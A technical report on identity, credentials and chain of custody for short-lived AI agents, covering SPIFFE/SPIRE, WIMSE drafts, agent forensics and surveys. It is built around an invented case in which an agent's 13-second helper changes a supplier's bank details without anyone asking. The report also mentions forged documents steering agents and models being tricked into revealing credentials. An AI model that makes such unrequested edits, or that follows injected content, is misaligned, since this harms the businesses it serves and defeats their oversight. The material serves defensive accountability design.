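# Attestation and chain of custody for short-lived AI agents

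## What a short-lived agent is and what should be known about it afterwards

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run code, call other software and message other agents. Definitions vary, and this one follows *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Many agents now exist for only seconds or minutes. A program starts an agent for a single task, and the agent acts, may start other agents, and then ends. Its effects, such as a changed database, a sent message or a payment, outlast it. When an effect turns out to be wrong, someone has to establish what the agent did, when, under which identity and on whose authority, even though the agent no longer exists.

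Engineers have several partial remedies. They give each agent a credential that lasts minutes, record the chain of delegation in that credential, link ordinary logs through shared identifiers, keep records in logs where later changes can be detected by calculation, and collect evidence of what software ran.

The best measurements of how long agents run come from coding. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (the time from when the agent starts work until it stops) lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, used a proprietary dataset on the same product and found a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. A turn can end with a question to the user while the agent stays available, so turn length shows only the rough scale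 of an agent's lifespan.

### From request to end

A person or a program makes a request, and software turns it into a running agent. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* shows a developer doing this with a single call that names the task, the model, the tools and the environment, and passes a reference to a vault, a store for secrets such as passwords. Each running copy of the agent software is called an instance. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each user session on Amazon's cloud gets its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processor, memory and files.

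The host program then loads the instance's instructions. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) in Claude Code normally begins with standing instructions, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository and a task message written by the parent model. It does not receive the parent's conversation, except in a variant called a fork, which copies the whole conversation. So an ordinary sub-agent works from another model's summary of what a person wanted, and may never see the person's own words. The host program loads permissions at the same point. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sub-agents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, the rules on what the agent may touch, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

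After that the agent runs in a loop. The host program sends the accumulated text to the model, and the model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool. The host carries out any tool request, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Only tool calls change anything in the world, and each goes out under whatever credential the host attaches to it. The model provider sees only part of this. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group the separate requests reaching its public interface into sessions of agent activity.

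An agent's tools may include one that starts further agents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and 20 running at once, with no cap on the total over a session. Codex defaults to six open threads and a single layer. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a feature of its API, has no fixed limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of sub-agents. A model usually decides during the run how many agents to start, so nobody can list them in advance.

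When the sub-agent finishes, it returns a final report to its parent. Its intermediate steps stay in a separate transcript, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days unless someone changes the setting. AWS terminates the microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours by default, and wipes its memory. Claude Code can resume many finished sub-agents under their old identifier. AWS creates a new environment when a request arrives with the identifier of a terminated session, so one identifier can refer to two different machines at different times.

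### Why developers build this way

The obvious reason to use short-lived agents is speed. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five sub-agents in parallel, each using several tools at once. Together, these two changes cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. However, multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as ordinary chats, and early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries.

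Isolation matters as much. A sub-agent can read dozens of files without filling its parent's context. Anthropic's developer guide recommends sub-agents for this reason, and because each one can be given narrow instructions and a short list of tools. A document reviewer with only read tools can't modify the documents by accident. Dividing work this way is good security practice, but it multiplies the number of actors that an investigator must later tell apart. Willison (2026) noted that coding tools widely supported the pattern by March 2026. Codex has an experimental function that takes a table, such as a list of unpaid invoices, starts one worker per row and gives each worker up to 1,800 seconds by default.

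### Ana's forty invoices

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Ana, a clerk, asks a coordinating agent to settle 40 supplier invoices |
| 10:00:05 | The coordinating agent starts four identical sub-agents |
| 10:00:20 | The third sub-agent starts a helper |
| 10:00:31 | The helper changes one supplier's bank details |
| 10:00:33 | The helper ends |
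| 10:01:00 | Every agent is gone |
| 21 days later | The supplier reports that it was never paid |

The helper existed for 13 seconds. Ana never asked for it and probably never knew about it. An investigator who opens the supplier database on day 21 finds an altered account number. The investigator then has to find out which instance acted, when, on whose authority, on what inputs, and whether the record of these facts is intact.

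Identifying the instance is harder than it looks because the four sub-agents are copies of the same software. Codex, for example, identifies a custom agent by its type name, and the nicknames it can show for separate copies are for display only. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four things that people conflate as "the agent's identity": the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the workload (a particular execution on a particular machine), and the authority that someone has delegated to the agent. In Ana's case, the four sub-agents have the same model and configuration but are separate workloads. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) makes much the same distinction between a logical agent and its current runtime presence. Many organisations cannot yet make this distinction in practice. *AI Identity* cites figures in which 21.9%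 treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

The time of the change matters because it helps show whether the change could have caused the error. If the payment left at 10:00:28 and the bank details changed at 10:00:31, the change cannot explain why the payment went astray. But the events are only three seconds apart, so a disagreement between two machines' clocks could reverse their recorded order.

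Authority passes from Ana, the principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts), through the coordinating agent and the third sub-agent to the helper. Ana asked for invoices to be paid. Whether that covers editing a supplier's bank details depends on both her original request and what each agent passed on to the next.

The company also needs to know what inputs the helper received. The helper may have read a forged invoice with a new account number, the third sub-agent may have garbled the task message, or the model may simply have made an error. The database row looks the same in all three cases, but the first is fraud by an outsider and the others are faults in the company's own system. Running the job again won't show which one happened, because agents take different paths between runs even with identical prompts, as Anthropic found in its research system. The records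 also sat for 21 days where an administrator, an intruder or a clean-up script could have altered them.

Published lists of what to keep overlap with these questions but don't match them exactly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls for a record of the instance, its operator, the authorising human or process, the available tools, the delegated scope, the period of validity and enough evidence to reconstruct later actions. A commentary in SC Media adds whether the agent started others and when it ended. It also points out that investigators normally expect the identity they are investigating to still exist, such as an employee who can answer questions or a server that still holds its logs. Neither list has a separate entry for the inputs or for the integrity of the record, and both omissions would cause problems in Ana's case.

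### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most of the remedies rest on a few pieces of cryptography, and the ideas are simple even where the mathematics is not.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file gives the same hash every time, but changing one digit of an account number in the file gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with a given SHA-256 hash, and trying files at random would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. So if someone stored the hash of the helper's record at 10:00:31, the investigator can recompute it on day 21 and compare the two. A match means the record is unchanged, provided that the stored hash is safe, because someone who can rewrite both the record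 and the stored hash can make them match.

A key pair can also link a record to whoever signed it. It consists of two related numbers: a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Working out the private key from the public one is infeasible. To sign a record m, a program computes a digital signature s from the private key and the hash of m. Anyone with the public key can then check whether s fits m. If it does, the record has not changed since it was signed, and whoever signed it had the private key. The record may still be false, because an agent can produce a valid signature for a false account of its own actions. If four sub-agents share one private key, nobody can tell from a signature which of them made it.

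The public key is only a number, so a certificate is needed to connect it to a name. A certificate is a document, signed by an authority, stating that a name goes with a public key from a start time until an expiry time. Expiry limits the damage from theft. If a thief copies a key whose certificate lasts five minutes, other systems will accept the key for at most five minutes. For short-lived agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documents valid for minutes, which software renews automatically.

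Expiry complicates later investigation, though. By day 21 the helper's certificate has long expired. The signature still verifies, because the calculation doesn't depend on the date, but the investigator needs to know that the helper signed while the certificate was valid. A time written into the record by the signer can't prove this, because someone who stole the key in the second week could sign a new record and date it 10:00:31. The investigator needs a time from an independent source and a saved copy of the certificate, since the helper no longer exists to supply one.

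### Three pairs of terms

An identifier is a name for an agent and proves nothing by itself, since writing "helper-7" in a log requires no secret. AWS lets the customer's application choose the session identifier and leaves the customer to keep track of which user each session belonged to. A credential, such as a certificate, is a signed document that ties an identifier to a cryptographic key, normally with an expiry time. Using helper-7's credential requires the matching private key.

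Authentication checks that a caller is who it claims to be, and authorization determines what that caller may do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* keeps the two in separate documents, with a workload identity for authentication and a delegation token for authorization. The token lists the human principal, the task, the permitted tools, the budget and an expiry. Ana's helper could have passed both checks and still made an edit that nobody at the company wanted. Its credential may have been genuine, and the database may well have had a rule letting payment agents edit supplier records.

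"Attestation" causes the most confusion, because the literature uses it in two senses. It can mean a digitally signed statement, such as "the helper changed this field at Ana's request". It can also mean remote attestation, which is evidence that lets a party elsewhere check what software is running on a machine. How far a signed statement can be trusted depends on the signer's honesty. Remote attestation could show that the machine was running the approved version of the agent program without showing what Ana had asked for.

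### Chain of custody when the exhibit is a record

Chain of custody comes from forensic practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Chain of Custody* defines it as a process that tracks evidence through collection, safeguarding and analysis by documenting each person who handled it, the date and time of each collection or transfer, and the purpose of the transfer. In the forensic-science lexicon in NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, the process runs from the item's collection to its final return or disposal. If police find a knife, for example, an officer seals it in a labelled bag, a technician signs for it at the laboratory, and a clerk signs it into storage. The paperwork is meant to satisfy a court that the knife it is shown is the one from the scene, and that nobody has compromised, contaminated or degraded it on the way. NIST's *Evidence Management*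 lists these three dangers.

NIST (2022), in a report on preserving digital evidence, already counts digital objects as well as physical storage media among the traditional sources. A seized disk can still be bagged as evidence, but a short-lived agent leaves nothing to seize once its process has ended and the host has wiped its memory. The exhibit therefore has to be a record of what the process did.

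Much of traditional chain-of-custody practice still applies to short-lived agents. Every handler still needs an entry, although most handlers are now programs that write, forward, store or export the record for the investigator. A hash replaces the sealed evidence bag as the way to show whether the record has been altered. The blog Trackr.Live lists among the standard principles that someone should keep an audit trail of every process applied to digital evidence, and that rule applies unchanged.

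The starting point does have to move, to the moment when some program makes the record. A knife exists whether or not the officer writes anything down, and a laboratory can test it twice. But there is no original of the helper's 13 seconds to compare with the record, so whatever its writer left out is lost. *Chain of custody*, from NHIMG, an industry group concerned with machine identities, extends the idea to short-lived sessions and access tokens but starts custody when someone detects an event. In Ana's case that is the day the supplier complains, so the record has no custodian for its first 21 days.

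## Where the record breaks when agents start and end quickly

On day 21 the investigator has four logs to check: those of the payment system, the cloud provider, the agent framework (the software that runs the agents and starts sub-agents) and the model provider.

The clearest trace of the damage is in the payment system, which recorded that an account called payments-agent changed one supplier's bank details at 10:00:31. An SC Media article on agent credentials gives the typical form of such an entry as "agent-service-account called expenses-api", which leaves out whose expense claim led to the call. The payment system's entry likewise omits both Ana's name and the helper's.

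The cloud provider's log covers machines. In an arrangement like Amazon's, where each user session gets one microVM, all six agents (the coordinating agent, its four sub-agents and the helper) may have run inside a single machine. If so, the log shows one machine starting at about 10:00:00 and stopping when the session timed out. It has no entry for the helper, because starting another agent inside a running machine doesn't involve the cloud provider.

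The framework's log is potentially much better. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) describe what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the open-source program OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual machine, performed one action at a time, copied the disk after each action and compared successive copies to see which files had changed. The session transcripts were the richest single source and contained the conversation, the model's reasoning traces and the tool calls. A separate file tracks the tasks that the main agent delegates. With files like these, an investigator could answer most of the questions about Ana's job. But the machine that ran Ana's agents is gone, so there is no disk to copy. Gruber and Hilgert had one because OpenClaw is meant to run around the clock on a machine that its owner keeps.

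The model provider may still have the helper's instructions word for word, because every step of every agent passed through its servers, but finding them is difficult. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace agents to their operators, a model vendor's logs identify the responsible run and the account behind it, but a vendor starting from an outside report has no efficient way to locate that run among many concurrent sessions. Ana's company at least knows its own account, though it would still have to pick the helper's few requests out of everything it sent that minute.

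The four logs share little except the time of day, which can't identify the agent because several were working at 10:00:31. Eight separate failures cause this problem, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

### One account for every agent

A service account is a login that belongs to software instead of a person. If all of Ana's agents use payments-agent, the entry at 10:00:31 could have come from any of the six, or from any other program that uses the account. This is often tolerable with ordinary software because, as SC Media points out, a traditional service account runs a predetermined workflow, so an investigator can also infer from its name roughly what the program was trying to do. But an agent decides during the run which systems to call and in what order, so the investigator can't tell from the name payments-agent whether anyone meant the agent to edit supplier records.

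Lending the agents Ana's login would be worse, because the record would name her as the one who redirected the money. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), whose company, Aurite AI, builds controls for agents, point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that when an agent uses a person's login, every later log shows the agent's action exactly as if the person had taken it.

### How many organisations can tell agents apart

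The most quoted figure is that more than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from humans' actions. A commentary in SC Media repeats it, while ITPro's headline, *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*, applies the figure to workers instead of organisations.

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports the survey behind the 68% figure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran it online in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the survey, 32% of organisations could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from humans' actions. The other 68% presumably include some that could make the distinction fairly well. The word "very" is missing from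 the report's own summary and from the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the underlying context or initiator, although only 25% agreed strongly.

Baron also asked how organisations typically represent an agent's identity when it acts. The most common answer was an application or workload identity (52%), followed by a shared or generic service account (43%), a dedicated identity for the agent (36%) and a human user's identity (31%). Another 12% were unsure. The answers total 174%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one, and the 43% may use shared accounts for only some of their agents.

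An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), found that only 28% of respondents could reliably trace agent actions to a human or system across all environments, while another 46% could do so in some environments. The combined 74% is close to Baron's 69%, and the two surveys differ mostly in how demanding the question was. Strata Identity, another vendor, commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey, which covered 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Only 21% of organisations keep a real-time inventory of their agents. Strata's own summary concludes from this that nearly 80% can't tell in real time what their agents are doing, which overstates the result because an inventory wouldn't show what agents are doing.

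A third survey gives the most favourable picture of identity. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, an API security company. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 54.5% of organisations require and enforce unique identities for agents, and a further 32.2% require them but enforce this inconsistently. However, 46% couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the past 30 days, a period that would include Ana's case.

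The share of organisations that give agents their own identity is 54.5% here, 36% in Baron's survey and 21.9% in the figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite. None of these estimates deserves much weight, because the samples are small, the questions differ and the sponsors in at least two of the three cases sell the remedy. In all three, however, shared and borrowed identities are common. The figures probably overstate how well organisations identify short-lived agents, because the questions, as the reports describe them, don't distinguish an agent from its running copies. A company that gives its invoice agent one dedicated identity counts as a success even though it can't tell Ana's four sub-agents apart.

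### Names that cover more than one agent

Suppose all four sub-agents log in as invoice-agent. The investigator can now rule out Ana and the company's other software, but can't tell which sub-agent started the helper. If the coordinating agent divided the work evenly, each sub-agent had ten invoices, so the investigator has to search 40 invoices for a forgery instead of ten. Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous workloads, which would make the search longer.

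OpenClaw's design avoids part of this problem. Each session has a readable key, such as agent:main:main, which the software uses to route messages. Each session also has a separate unique identifier, as does each run within it. But if another system copies only the readable key into its log, that log can't distinguish between sessions or runs that share the key.

Better names for agents don't settle which agent caused a harm. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed forensic architecture for groups of agents, uses the term "attribution laundering" for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until no single one makes a difference to the outcome. A common test of whether an act caused a harm is whether the harm would have happened without it. If all four sub-agents had read the same forged notice, and any of them would have started a helper to act on it, removing the third sub-agent would not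 have prevented the harm. The same is true of the other three, so none of them counts as a cause under this test.

When a host pauses and copies an agent, the records of two different runs can share one name. Suppose the host saved the third sub-agent's state at 10:00:15 and then restored two copies from it. Both copies have the same name, the same conversation up to 10:00:15 and, if it was in the saved memory, the same private key. One copy starts the helper, while the other pays its invoices and finishes normally. On day 21 the records under that name seem to describe a single agent that did both things, and signatures made with a shared key can't distinguish the copies. Resuming an agent can cause a milder version of this problem. Amazon's service can attach an old session identifier to a new machine, so an investigator who joins records by that identifier may merge two runs that happened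 hours apart.

### Sub-agents that nobody registered

A company's identity system, its directory of accounts and credentials, gains an entry when someone registers an employee or sets up a service. No one did either at 10:00:20, when the third sub-agent made a tool call and the framework started the helper. In OpenClaw, sub-agents operate under the primary agent's authority. If Ana's framework works the same way, the helper needed no new account, and only the framework's own files record that the helper had a parent.

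Oswal and Cadeddu argue that anyone who can call an API can create an agent, and that an agent may exist only for the length of a task. If a person has to register each agent first, they argue, developers will either skip the step or run agents outside the system to avoid the delay. They add that checks on identity and permission apply only to agents that present themselves, so the records of those checks omit any agent that never asks for permission.

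Surveys suggest that companies lose track even of agents that run much longer than 13 seconds. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security professionals, commissioned by the vendor Token Security and reported by The Paypers, 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their environments. The identity company Okta surveyed more than 300 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* and found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were or what those agents could access. Inventories help companies track these longer-running agents, but are a poor way to catch a short-lived helper. An inventory that scanned the company's systems once a minute would have had about a 22% chance (13 seconds out of 60) of seeing Ana's helper.

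### What is gone by day 21

Routine cleanup deletes much of the evidence. A container is a packaged program that runs with its own file system. When the host removes the container, it normally discards any files the program wrote there. OpenClaw writes its transcripts to a hidden folder in the user's home directory and its runtime logs to a folder for temporary files. On a personal computer, the transcripts stay until someone deletes them. On a machine that closes after 15 idle minutes, both sets of files would be gone by about 10:16 unless a program had already copied them elsewhere.

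*Auditable Agents* (2026) treats missing or detached logs as a structural feature of agent deployments. It describes a method that lets an auditor work out which agent produced each segment of a combined output, even after the identity labels and orchestration logs are gone. The evaluation used groups of four to six agents arranged as chains, stars and trees. The method doesn't recover which agent communicated with which, so it wouldn't show Ana's company the link between the helper and the third sub-agent. It would also have little evidence to work from, because the helper's most important output was one account number in a database field.

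Even a log that survives may omit the text the model had read. A typical entry for a tool call records the tool, the time and perhaps the new account number. For ordinary software that can be enough, because an investigator can rerun the same version of the code on the same input and watch what it does. An agent may act differently when rerun. Gruber and Hilgert attribute this to the model, the environment and the accumulated context jointly determining which tools an agent uses.

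The text is especially important because a hostile document can steer an agent, and *HANSARD* notes that content still measurably influences agents even when a label marks it as untrusted. The forged invoice may still be in the company's mailbox, but the task message from the third sub-agent to the helper existed only inside the framework and in the requests to the model provider. The tool's definition can be lost too. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that if a company can change what an action means, a record that only names the action doesn't show what it meant at the time. Their system keeps every version of a definition and links each record to the version in force.

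The helper's credential also expired long before day 21. An investigator can check that a long-running server still holds its private key by sending it a random number to sign. The investigator can't test the helper this way, because its key was lost with the machine's memory. A signature on the helper's record therefore needs independent proof of its date, which an outside log can provide if it receives the record at the time of signing.

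Credentials that last too long create a different doubt, about who used them. Computertrends' *Zabezpečte své AI agenty, než bude pozdě*, a Czech article on agent security, gives the example of a 30-second task with a credential valid for an hour, which leaves 59.5 minutes in which an attacker could use it. If the helper's credential had lasted until 11:00, even reliable proof that someone used it at 10:40 wouldn't show that the helper had used it, because the helper had ended at 10:00:33. In Baron's survey, 20% of organisations renewed agents' credentials continuously or at each use, 21% did so monthly or less often, 9% rarely or never did, and 33% didn't know. Expiry is therefore not yet the main difficulty for most companies.

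### Where the company's records stop

Ana's job involved several organisations: her employer, the cloud provider, the model provider and perhaps an outside firm that hosts the supplier database. *HANSARD* observes that record-keeping duties assume that an operator controls its own logs. When agents from several organisations work together, no party holds the whole record. *HANSARD* also says that owners of proprietary systems routinely withhold evidence from the people they use it against. The supplier is in the weakest position because it knows that no money arrived but has no access to any of the four logs.

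*Who Owns This Agent?* describes the same gap from the side of a service that an agent has harmed. The service can see the agent's actions, accounts and network traffic, but none of these identifies the model vendor, the session or the customer behind the agent. Hugging Face was reconstructing the 2026 intrusion into its systems while OpenAI separately discovered the anomaly in its own evaluation. The paper calls for a protocol for turning an interaction that an affected party observed into a request the vendor can quickly match to a run. Such a protocol would help the database host find the right vendor, but only if the vendor still has its logs when the request arrives.

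### What containers and serverless functions have in common with agents

People disagree about how much of this problem is new. Containers and serverless functions (code that a cloud provider runs on request and stops when it finishes) also often run only briefly. After a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Flanagan wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that much of the discussion was familiar. In her account, that community has worked on authentication, delegation and accountability for decades, and AI brings back the poorly solved parts at greater speed and scale.

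According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, instead found that agents need a separate risk framework. Its team had meant to extend an existing one. Its reasons included that agents have no fixed location, may exist for seconds and can be copied at scale. These traits distinguish agents from humans, but containers also have no fixed location, and engineers start identical copies of them every day.

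Comparing agents with other short-lived software, one failure at a time, gives a more mixed answer.

| Failure | Containers and serverless functions | What changes when a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Same failure | The account's name no longer indicates the purpose of a call |
| Shared or reused names | Same failure | Copies with the same instructions may act differently |
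| Unrecorded start | The platform can normally log each start | A sub-agent can start inside a running program, at a moment nobody planned |
| Logs lost with the machine | Same failure | The lost files may include the only account of why the agent acted |
| Input text not kept | Code and saved inputs often allow a rerun | A rerun may take a different path |
| Expired credential | Same failure | Nothing |
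| Records split between organisations | Same failure | The company may not know in advance which outside services the agent will call |
| Pausing, copying and resuming | Snapshots of virtual machines cause it too | The copied conversation goes on shaping each copy's decisions |

Unrecorded starts and missing text are the problems most likely to be new. Both arise because the model can choose what to do, which also makes the tools companies already use to identify software less reliable. According to Computertrends, those tools assume that access follows predictable patterns, that developers know at deployment which resources a program needs, and that each login involves a single actor. An agent that picks its own tools and starts its own helpers can violate all three assumptions.

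Oswal and Cadeddu note that reading a service's code reveals every call it can make. If an ordinary serverless function had been paying Ana's invoices, the investigator could read its code, find that no line edits bank details, and rule it out. The helper is harder to rule out this way because its code would show only that it could call whichever tools the framework gave it.

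## Giving each agent a short-lived identity as a workload

Containers have many of the same failures as agents, and engineers have already built identity systems for containers. Some people who write internet standards conclude that those systems fit agents too. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a workload, a running piece of software that needs its own identity to call other software. Under this definition, an agent differs from other workloads mainly in calling a language model repeatedly until the model or the surrounding program ends the loop. The payment system that received the call at 10:00:31 must identify the calling program and check what that program may do, as it would for a container, but it needs no information about the model.

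The draft, called AIMS after the Agent Identity Management System it describes, proposes no new protocol. AIMS argues that many groups are designing agent identity separately, often unaware of earlier work, and that the results may duplicate one another and fail to work together. Kasselman and colleagues, who wrote it, work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity systems. By September 2026 the working group on workload identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means the group will develop the text, which is still a long way from a standard.

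Under AIMS, every agent has exactly one identifier and an expiring credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. AIMS rules out fixed API keys for this purpose. An API key is a secret string that works for anyone who holds it, carries no identity and usually stays valid for a long time. AIMS also forbids giving the language model access to any credential, because a hostile document could trick the model into revealing it. In Ana's case, the framework would hold the helper's key and use it whenever the model requested a tool call.

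### How SPIRE issues a credential

AIMS relies on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used set of specifications. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE as a production-ready implementation of these specifications. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, such as spiffe://company.example/payments/invoice-helper. Here, company.example names the trust domain, which is the set of systems that accept identities from one authority, and /payments/invoice-helper names the workload within that domain.

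A SPIRE server is the authority, and a small program on each machine handles the workloads there. SPIRE calls this program an agent, but it contains no language model, so "node program" is a less confusing name.

The server first checks the machine. On Kubernetes, a common system for running containers, the node program presents a Kubernetes-issued token, which the server verifies with Kubernetes. On the large commercial clouds, according to the blog youngju.dev (2026), the node program presents an identity document issued by the cloud provider for that machine. For an ordinary Linux machine, SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes a simpler method, a join token that works only once.

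Next, the running program, or process, that needs an identity connects to the node program through a local socket, a channel inside the machine, without presenting a password or key. A guide by the vendor Evertrust explains that the operating system's kernel identifies the process and its user account to the node program. The node program can then look up the process's pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs one or more containers), its service account, and the hashes of its program file and container image (the packaged program from which the container started).

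Attestation lets a program that has just started, with no secret of its own, prove what it is. The process can't misreport the properties used to identify it because they are read from the machine it runs on. They are only as reliable as that machine, however, since an attacker who controls the kernel can make it report anything. Whoever creates the pod also controls some of these properties, such as its labels. If an agent framework let a model choose the labels on a new pod, any rule based on those labels would depend on the model's choices.

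The node program then compares the properties with registration entries from the server. Each entry is a rule that maps properties to an identifier. In KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE*, for example, any pod in the "backend" namespace (a named subdivision of the system) that uses the "payments" service account receives the same payments identifier. An administrator writes such a rule once, and it covers every matching pod that starts later, so nobody would have needed to register Ana's helper at 10:00:20. A helper that matched no rule would get no credential, and any system that requires one would refuse its calls.

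If an entry matches, the node program makes a key pair and asks the server to sign a certificate containing the public key and the identifier. SPIFFE calls the signed document an SVID. An SVID can also be a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text with named fields. SPIFFE's basic JWT version is a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it, whereas a certificate can't be used to prove identity without the private key.

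By default, SPIRE's certificates last one hour and its JWTs last five minutes, but operators can change both lifetimes. According to KubeDojo's *Module 4.8*, the node program caches the credentials and replaces certificates before they expire, without restarting the workload. A helper that runs for 13 seconds would never need a renewal, and a default certificate would remain valid for almost an hour after the helper finished. A default JWT would remain valid for less than five minutes, but a thief could use it without also stealing a key.

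Kasselman and colleagues treat short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, the practice of announcing that a credential is no longer valid. The authority can instead stop issuing new credentials. That works well for a long-running service, but the helper's access ends only when its credential expires, unless the company adds another way to block it.

### Proving possession of the key

The simplest way to use a certificate is mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption protocol behind secure websites, and in its mutual form both sides present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. But many companies put a gateway in front of their systems. The gateway ends the helper's encrypted connection and opens a second one to the payment system, which then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the helper's.

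The IETF's WIMSE group (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) is working on credentials that still work in this situation. The main new one in *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) is the Workload Identity Token, which travels with the request itself. It contains the workload's identifier, an expiry time and the workload's public key, and the identity server signs the whole token. Campbell and colleagues expect workloads to refresh it every few hours, and the token in their example lasts one hour. Unlike SPIFFE's basic JWT, it must not be used as a bearer token, so the caller has to prove that it holds the matching private key.

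One way to prove this is a second, short-lived token that the caller makes and signs for the occasion. Kasselman and colleagues list its usual contents: the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. The payment system would check the helper's call roughly as follows:

1. It verifies the identity server's signature on the identity token, using a public key that it already trusts.
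2. It takes the helper's public key from that token.
3. It uses that key to verify the signature on the second token.
4. It checks that the second token is addressed to the payment system, has not expired and has not already arrived once.

Someone who copied the identity token from a log would fail at step 3, because the private key never leaves the caller during this exchange.

In another WIMSE method, the caller signs the request. The signature covers, among other things, the request's type and path, the identity token and a hash of the body. This is more useful to an investigator because the body of the helper's request would contain the new account number. If the payment system kept the body, the signature and the identity token, the investigator could show on day 21 that the holder of the helper's key had signed a request containing that number. The investigator would also need the identity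 server's public key from that time and independent evidence of the date.

These methods are unfinished. In June 2026, the group's IETF page, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, listed seven active drafts and no published standard. SPIFFE certificates are available now, but a company that wants the stronger form of evidence has to build on a specification that may still change.

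### What the helper's credential contains

Suppose Ana's company runs each sub-agent and helper in its own pod, and an administrator has written a rule for invoice helpers. At 10:00:20 the helper receives a Workload Identity Token that is valid for one hour.

| Field | Helper's token | Use on day 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The invoice-helper identifier, including the company's trust domain | Names the kind of software that called |
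| Issuer (recommended) | The company's identity server | Points to the server that may have a record of the issuance |
| Issue and expiry times | 10:00:20 and 11:00:20 | Show that the token was valid at 10:00:31 |
| Public key | The key made for this credential | Lets the investigator check saved signatures |
| Token number (optional) | A unique string | Connects the call to the issuance record |

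The payment system can now write a much more detailed entry than "payments-agent changed one supplier's bank details". Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to contain at least the authenticated agent identifier, the person or system that delegated the task (if any), the resource, the requested action, whether it was allowed, the time, and a number for matching the request with other records. They also want the records to include any risk information that influenced the decision, and any later revocation and its cause.

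The company's investigator would therefore learn that an authenticated invoice helper asked to edit a particular supplier's record and that the payment system allowed it. Ana's name would appear only if a separate authorization token supplied it, usually through OAuth, a standard for delegated access. The minimum list doesn't include the old and new account numbers, the invoice or the third sub-agent's message, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to explain why the helper made the change.

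A second record would come from the identity server. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) says that identity services typically log each issuance. Where a gateway is involved, it recommends recording both the identity that opened the connection and the identity in the request. With both records, the investigator could trace the helper's token number from the payment system back to when the token was issued, and perhaps to a particular pod.

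All of this assumes that the helper was a separate process, because SPIRE gives identities to processes. Some frameworks can run several agents inside a single program, keeping a separate conversation for each and sending them to the model in turn. The coordinating agent, its four sub-agents and the helper would then be the same process to the kernel, with the same properties, so they would share one credential however carefully the company had configured SPIRE. The company may have to change how it starts sub-agents to benefit from workload identity, and separate pods take time and memory that a 13-second helper might not justify.

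Even with separate pods, the framework's code holds the key, because the model isn't allowed to access it. A valid signature shows that some program with access to the helper's key made the call, but not that the helper's model requested it. A faulty framework could attach the wrong agent's credential to a tool call.

### Identity in a system that approves each action

Oswal and Cadeddu use this kind of identity in a control system for agents. The platform observes what a workload is, where it runs and which service account it uses, then gives it a credential that lasts minutes. Before each action, the agent uses that credential to ask for permission over mutual TLS.

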